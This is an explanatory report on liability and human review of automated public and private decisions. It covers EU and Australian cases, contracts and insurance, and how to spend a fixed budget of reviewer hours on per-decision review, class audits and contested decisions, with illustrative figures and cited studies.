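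The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. It applies to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. The directive could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but not a rejected job applicant or someone refused credit. The cleaner couldn't claim her lost support or moving costs. She might have a case if the eviction had made her clinically depressed, but she would first have to persuade a court that a wrong benefit calculation makes software unsafe.

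In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more kinds of harm. Claimants would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, for example a deployer who ignored the instructions. But courts could then have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output, and ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on each country's law.

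Even that proposal would have done little for people whose cases had a human reviewer. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than any other human mistake. The presumption might have helped the cleaner if the software had ended her support by itself, but probably not if an official had clicked "approve" after fifteen seconds. A review that added almost nothing to the decision could therefore have made her claim harder to prove.

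### Robodebt: compensation without personal sanctions

The Australian government agreed in November 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation for Robodebt, on top of refunding the money it had taken. Shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, the compensation would be just under A$300 each. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 said the evidence before him did not show that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful.

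The Royal Commission then published much of what officials had known, including records of early warnings that emerged only because it had the power to demand them. Lawyers for the victims used this evidence to challenge the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

All this money came from taxpayers. In September 2024, nearly four years after the first settlement, Australia's Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. It could penalise only those still working in the public service. The corruption findings against two officials followed in 2026, but these are not criminal convictions.

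For someone who had borrowed money to pay a false debt, prompt compensation probably mattered more than punishment. But the people who chose averaging didn't bear its cost, so the settlements alone gave their successors little personal reason to behave differently. After the Uber crash, by contrast, the safety driver received a criminal sentence, although the company's software had also failed.

### Does adding a reviewer move liability?

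Suppose again that the invented agency bought its software, and now requires an official to approve every decision. This requirement shifts some responsibility from the developer to the agency, because the developer can argue that it supplied only advice, which the agency had promised to check. Workday makes a version of this argument, and the withdrawn EU proposal accepted it in principle. But under the Product Liability Directive, the injured person can still claim full compensation from the developer. *Mobley* may show how far the argument succeeds in American discrimination law.

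The agency doesn't avoid liability by blaming the software either. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Courts elsewhere might well reach the same result without a specific law, because the employer chose the tool.

When a review fails, the agency usually pays and its official usually takes the blame. In most legal systems an employer must pay for mistakes its staff make at work, and the employer has more money, so claimants sue it. The official is unlikely to pay the cleaner anything, but she can lose a promotion or her job, and a nurse or doctor can lose a licence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that legal accountability stays with the organisation, and treats a reviewer's routine approvals as evidence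 that the oversight was badly designed. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

Doctors are the main exception. Patients can often sue them personally, and *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible when AI only assists. A doctor might also be negligent for ignoring an AI tool that has become part of normal care. In surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public also seems to hold doctors responsible, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions.

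### Contracts and insurance

The developer's share of the bill depends on its contract with the agency. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the past year. If the agency pays 200,000 a year for its software and owes its claimants 3 million for the payday errors, such a limit leaves the agency to pay 2.8 million, even if the developer was entirely at fault. The contract may also require the agency to have a person review every output. If the agency skips some reviews, or does them in fifteen seconds, the developer may argue that it owes nothing.

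A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask for an *indemnity*, a promise that the developer will cover claims caused by faults in the software. The indemnity is worth only as much as the developer can afford to pay. The deployer can also ask for test results, access to logs and prompt warning of known errors. These terms may matter more to claimants than the indemnity, because they make the fault easier to find.

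Insurance spreads the cost of a failure and makes it more likely that there is money to pay it. A hospital's malpractice policy may pay an injured patient long before the hospital and the developer settle their dispute. But cover for AI has become less certain. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. These exclusions might affect a chatbot that gives claimants wrong advice but wouldn't affect a simple pay formula.

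Many liability policies also exclude problems the customer knew about but didn't disclose before the policy began. If the agency's audit finds the payday fault in March and the agency renews its insurance in June without mentioning the fault, the insurer may refuse to pay. This exclusion gives agencies another reason to act on audit findings, but it also further discourages badly run agencies from doing audits. Insurers could counter this by charging less to customers who test their systems and fix the faults they find.

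The table compares the usual position under each kind of review. The details vary between countries and between public and private organisations.

| Review that failed | Who is named | What a claimant or regulator must prove | Who can sue or enforce | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision review | The reviewer, though her employer usually pays | That this decision was wrong or careless, and that it caused harm | The person affected; a professional body or, rarely, a prosecutor | The reviewer takes the blame for a rule she didn't choose, and others harmed by it get nothing |
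| Class review | The deployer, and sometimes the developer whose score or rule many people share | That the same practice affected the whole group; in negligence cases, that the organisation knew or should have known | A group of claimants; a regulator | People with isolated errors can't join, and missing records can defeat the claim |
| System-boundary review | The organisation that approved the rule, the developer, or both | That the rule was unlawful, the product defective or the approval careless | Regulators, groups of claimants and, for injuries, individuals against the developer | Each organisation blames the other, purely financial harm may fall outside product liability, and the people who chose the rule rarely pay |

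## Dividing a fixed amount of review among the three points

Each kind of review leaves gaps that another could fill, but reviewers' time is limited. Suppose the invented agency has 2,000 reviewer hours a year, a tenth of what it needs to read every file. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the time available. If the agency tried to read all 100,000 files, it would have 72 seconds for each. The paper cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

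The agency therefore has to leave most files unread. What matters is how it uses the hours it has.

### Two ways to spend 2,000 hours

The figures here are illustrative. They assume the weaker reviewers described earlier, who catch 50% of isolated errors and 10% of payday errors, and wrongly change 0.5% of correct decisions.

In Design A, officials read 10,000 files drawn at random, for 12 minutes each. These files contain about 200 isolated errors and 300 payday errors. The officials correct 100 of the isolated errors and 30 of the payday errors, but they also make about 48 false corrections.

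In Design B, the agency spends half its hours on audit samples. Every quarter, officials draw 25 files from each of the ten classes and spend an hour deciding each one afresh, which takes 1,000 hours a year. By the end of March, they have found about eight errors in the faulty class and at most one or two in most of the others. Nearly all the errors in the faulty class have the same cause, so the agency corrects the rule. The rule has already produced 750 payday errors, but the correction prevents the other 2,250.

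| Illustrative figures | Isolated errors left | Payday errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Design A | 1,900 | 2,970 | 48 | 4,918 |
| Design B, rule corrected | 2,000 | 750 | 0 | 2,750 |
| Design B, first quarter's errors also put right | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

Design B keeps its other 1,000 hours for decisions that claimants contest, and the totals don't include the benefit of that work. Some of those hours may be needed to deal with the faulty class. Reopening its 2,500 files from the first quarter takes 500 hours, and testing and correcting the rule took 200 in the earlier illustration. That would leave 300 hours, enough for 600 contested decisions at half an hour each.

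Design B is better only if the agency acts on what the audit finds. If the agency doesn't change the rule, almost 5,000 errors remain, slightly more than under Design A.

### If every error is isolated

Now suppose the agency still makes 5,000 errors, but they are all isolated, with 500 in each class. Each quarterly audit finds about one error per class. Because the errors have nothing in common, there is no faulty rule to correct, and a year of audits takes 1,000 hours but corrects only the 50 or so errors in the samples.

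Routing can do much more if the agency can predict where the errors are. Suppose it can pick out 10,000 files that contain half the errors. Officials who read those files would correct 1,250 errors and make 38 false corrections.

Contested decisions also become more important. Now 1,000 of the agency's 20,000 adverse decisions are wrong. If 10% of the people with wrong decisions and 2% of those with correct ones ask for a review, the agency gets 480 requests, which take 240 hours.

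| Illustrative use of time, all errors isolated | Hours | Errors removed, net | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit samples | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Random files | 2,000 | 203 | 10 |
| Contested decisions | 240 | 48 | 5 |
| Files chosen by risk | 2,000 | 1,213 | 1.6 |

If the agency can't predict which decisions are likely to be wrong, routing is no better than reading random files, and reviewing contested decisions becomes the best use of its time. These reviews may catch more errors than the table suggests, because a claimant can supply evidence that the file lacks. If that raised the catch rate to 80%, each correction would take about three hours. But the agency can't expand this work much on its own, since 900 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused never ask for a review.

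*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) formulates the routing problem as choosing a confidence threshold that balances expected losses, including errors that remain after review, against the cost of review, while keeping total review time within the organisation's capacity. The agency could rank its files by expected benefit per hour of review and work down the list until the hours run out. A file that takes an hour would then need five times the benefit of one that takes 12 minutes to rank equally.

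At the start of the year, the agency doesn't know whether its errors have a common cause. One quarter's audit would take 250 hours and would help it find out. If all the errors turn out to be isolated, the agency will have missed about 150 corrections it could have made by reading risky files instead. If there is a fault like the payday rule, the audit prevents 2,250 errors. On these figures, it makes sense to audit first unless the chance of such a fault is below about one in fifteen.

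### When harm and time differ

Making every error ten times as harmful can make a design worth paying for, but it doesn't change which design is better. If review costs 50 an hour, Design A costs about 1,200 for each error it prevents, so it is worth using only where an error costs more than that. Design B costs about 44 for each error it prevents, even counting the hours set aside for contested cases.

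The ranking can change if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose that, in the original mix of 2,000 isolated errors and 3,000 payday errors, the riskiest 10,000 files contain half of the isolated errors but no payday errors, because the software treats the payday cases as easy refusals. Reading these files removes about 455 errors, net, while Design B prevents 2,250. Routing would do more good only if an isolated error were at least about five times as harmful as a payday error. This is possible if isolated errors make people lose their homes while payday errors only delay small payments.

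The length of the correction window matters most for the 750 errors that happen before the first audit. Even if the agency restores everyone's support on the last day of March, it prevents permanent harm to only about 500 people with a 60-day window, or about 250 with a 30-day window. If officials read the files first, the agency would help fewer people in time, because 2,000 hours a year is the work of one and a quarter officials, who would need three months for 500 hours of reading.

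The agency can shorten the wait without spending more by auditing eight files per class every month instead of 25 every quarter. In the faulty class, there is about a 78% chance that at least two of the eight are wrong, compared with about 1% in an ordinary class. The agency would probably notice the fault after one month and 250 errors. If it doesn't, it will still have 24 files from each class to look at by the end of March. But monthly audits require officials to investigate occasional false alarms.

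### Four questions for choosing

The best division of the hours changed each time the facts about the errors changed. Four questions capture the facts that matter most.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do many errors have the same cause? | Audit classes and correct the rule | Spend more on routing and contested decisions |
| Can the agency predict which decisions are wrong? | Send those cases to a person | Sample at random and make contesting easy |
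| Can it undo an error in time? | Review after the decision may be enough | Hold the decision, or don't let the software make it |
| Can a reviewer tell a right decision from a wrong one? | Give her the cases where errors do most harm | Improve her evidence or change the rule first |

Contested cases don't reliably show whether errors have a common cause, because the people who contest decisions aren't typical. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal advisory body, cites a study in which unappealed decisions contained errors about as often as decisions in general.

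A fixed amount of review covers far more of the errors if the agency can predict which decisions are wrong. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the 5% of hiring decisions that a bias measure ranked highest included 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. A reviewer would still have to recognise the problem in each case. The agency can test its own predictions by auditing some files that its router flags and some that it doesn't. If the flagged 10% of files contain half the errors, about 25% of the flagged files will have errors, compared with under 3% of the rest. If both rates are close to 5%, the flags are useless.

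A fixed confidence threshold is a poor way to keep review within a fixed number of hours. The threshold in Yorke's experiment flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. At those rates, reviewing the agency's flagged decisions would take between 180 and 8,200 hours. It would be safer to decide how many files officials can read and then choose the riskiest. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026), a simulation with AI auditors, found that putting risky cases first raised coverage from 65.6% to 91.7% at the same capacity. When the auditors had too much work, they reached fewer cases but judged those about as well as before. The patent research, however, suggests that people judge less carefully when they are short of time.

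The agency has to compare the correction window with how long a competent review takes, including the wait in the queue. When the window is shorter, Ghanem recommends setting limits on the action in advance instead of putting it in a queue for approval.

The agency can use files it has already audited to measure whether reviewers recognise errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests having people decide past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The agency could mix 1,000 audited files into the ordinary queue, which would take 200 hours to review. If the officials miss nine in ten payday errors, having them review more files won't help, but giving them payslips might. The same paper recommends leaving some decisions to people, so that they keep the skills they need to check the software.

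### How one kind of review improves another

Contested decisions can reveal a faulty rule before an audit does. The agency makes 250 payday errors a month, and if one in ten of the people affected contests the decision, officials see 25 of these cases. If reviewers recognise only 10% of the errors in those cases, they correct two or three a month. By the end of March they have made seven or eight corrections for the same reason. That is enough to prompt someone to check the rule, provided the agency records the reasons and somebody reads them.

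The Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration hears appeals from people whose disability claims a judge has refused, and can send a case back to the judge. By the early 2000s, according to Ho and colleagues, the agency had found that the reasons for sending cases back stayed largely the same and that judges had not changed their behaviour much. The Council then began to record errors in a standard form. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes about 170 types of error, many with matching training material. If one judge kept making a mistake, the Council could send that judge the relevant training. If nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the Council took this as a sign that the policy needed clarifying.

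The Board of Veterans' Appeals had similar information but made less use of it. Curda, of Congress's audit office, testified in *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023) that the Board checked about 300 draft decisions a month and tracked how its decisions fared in court. Over three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, yet Board officials said they had not fully analysed what caused the most common errors. Judges could choose not to correct the errors that checks found, and the Board didn't monitor whether they corrected them. This may help explain why Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues found, in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), that the Board's earlier random checks made no appreciable difference to appeals or reversals.

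Audits can also improve routing. Before the agency corrects the payday rule, 32% of decisions in that class are wrong, and every file is worth reading. Afterwards, only 2% are wrong. Reading those files would still correct about twice as many errors as it added, but each hour would remove only about a seventh as many errors as before, so officials' time is better used on riskier files or contested decisions. *PairAudit* (2026) tested a related idea on network-security data, using part of a fixed review budget to check whether a proposed change in routing would help before adopting it. With the checks counted against the budget, this raised net corrections from about 225 to 328 in one test and from about 1,098 to 1,887 in another. Errors in network data may be easier to confirm than errors in a benefits claim, so the agency shouldn't expect gains of the same size.

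An agency can also use what it learns to plan its next audit. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that learns which tasks benefit most from human checks. Its estimates were as accurate as those from spreading checks evenly, and it needed up to 22.7% fewer checks. The agency could similarly sample fewer files from stable classes, as long as it keeps sampling some from every class.

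Limits on the software protect people while the agency acts on a finding. Design B assumes that the agency corrects the rule immediately, but each month of delay adds 250 errors. The agency can prevent these errors by stopping the software from ending support in that class until the new rule is ready. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example in which a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. This worked example shows how findings should be passed on, but provides no data on whether they are.

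A limit can also protect reviewers from overload. Reopening 2,500 files may leave officials too little time for contested decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing or pausing automated work, or adding reviewers, when the review load passes a set maximum.

### Studies of combined designs

We found no field study that divided a fixed number of reviewer hours among all three points and counted the remaining errors, though one may exist. The closest design with measured results is a simulation using past fraud data.

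Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, considers a financial company that can automatically approve or block a transaction, or send it to an analyst. The company also audits a random share of transactions, including some that the software would have handled alone. It may automate decisions for a range of risk scores only while the audits show, after allowing for chance, that the error rate is below a limit. Analysts decide the rest, and the same staff do the audits.

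On one day in the online-shopping data, the available audits covered 6,643 transactions and had found 85 errors. This put the upper estimate of the error rate at 1.91%, just under the 2% limit, so the software approved 2,777 transactions and analysts decided the other 490. The analysts also audited 308 of the approved transactions, so people examined 798 of the day's 3,267 transactions, or 24%. Of the approved transactions, 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent.

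Deng then varied the share of transactions audited, with results arriving after three days:

| Share of transactions audited | Share that people examined in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few audits, the company couldn't show that automation was safe, so analysts had to decide more cases, while too many audits used up the time that automation saved. The best audit rate differed between datasets, so 10% isn't a general rule. Late audit results also made automation harder to justify. In data on blockchain transactions, with 20% audited, the share automated fell from 75.3% when results arrived immediately to 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

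Old audit results are weaker evidence because the error rate may have risen since. Deng's formula for the smallest error-free sample makes this concrete. With a 5% chance of being misled, it is:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − (limit − allowance))

The allowance is how much the error rate might have risen since the audited decisions were made. With a limit of 2% and no allowance, the invented agency needs the same 150 or so correct decisions in a row as before. If the rate might have risen by one percentage point, it needs about 300. If the rate might have risen by two points, no sample is large enough, and the agency needs more recent evidence.

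The simulated audits reveal the answer recorded in the data, so the results don't show how many frauds real analysts would miss. Deng also counts reviews rather than hours and doesn't model queues. The trade-off between too few audits and too many should still apply to other organisations, but the best audit rate will depend on how well and how quickly their reviewers work.

Social Security is the nearest real-world example. It combined individual appeals with random samples, reviews of particular problems, training and clearer policies, and in 2013 it capped each judge at 960 decisions a year. Ray and Lubbers report that the Appeals Council sent 21.8% of its cases back to judges in fiscal year 2010 and 14.3% in 2014.

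This is encouraging but weak evidence. Human judges rather than software made the decisions, several things changed at once, and there was no comparison group. Ray also helped to run the programme. The Council's figure could have fallen because judges improved or because the Council became more lenient. The courts provide an outside check. The cases they sent back fell from 49.5% of new court filings in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013, but rose again to 47.4% in 2014.
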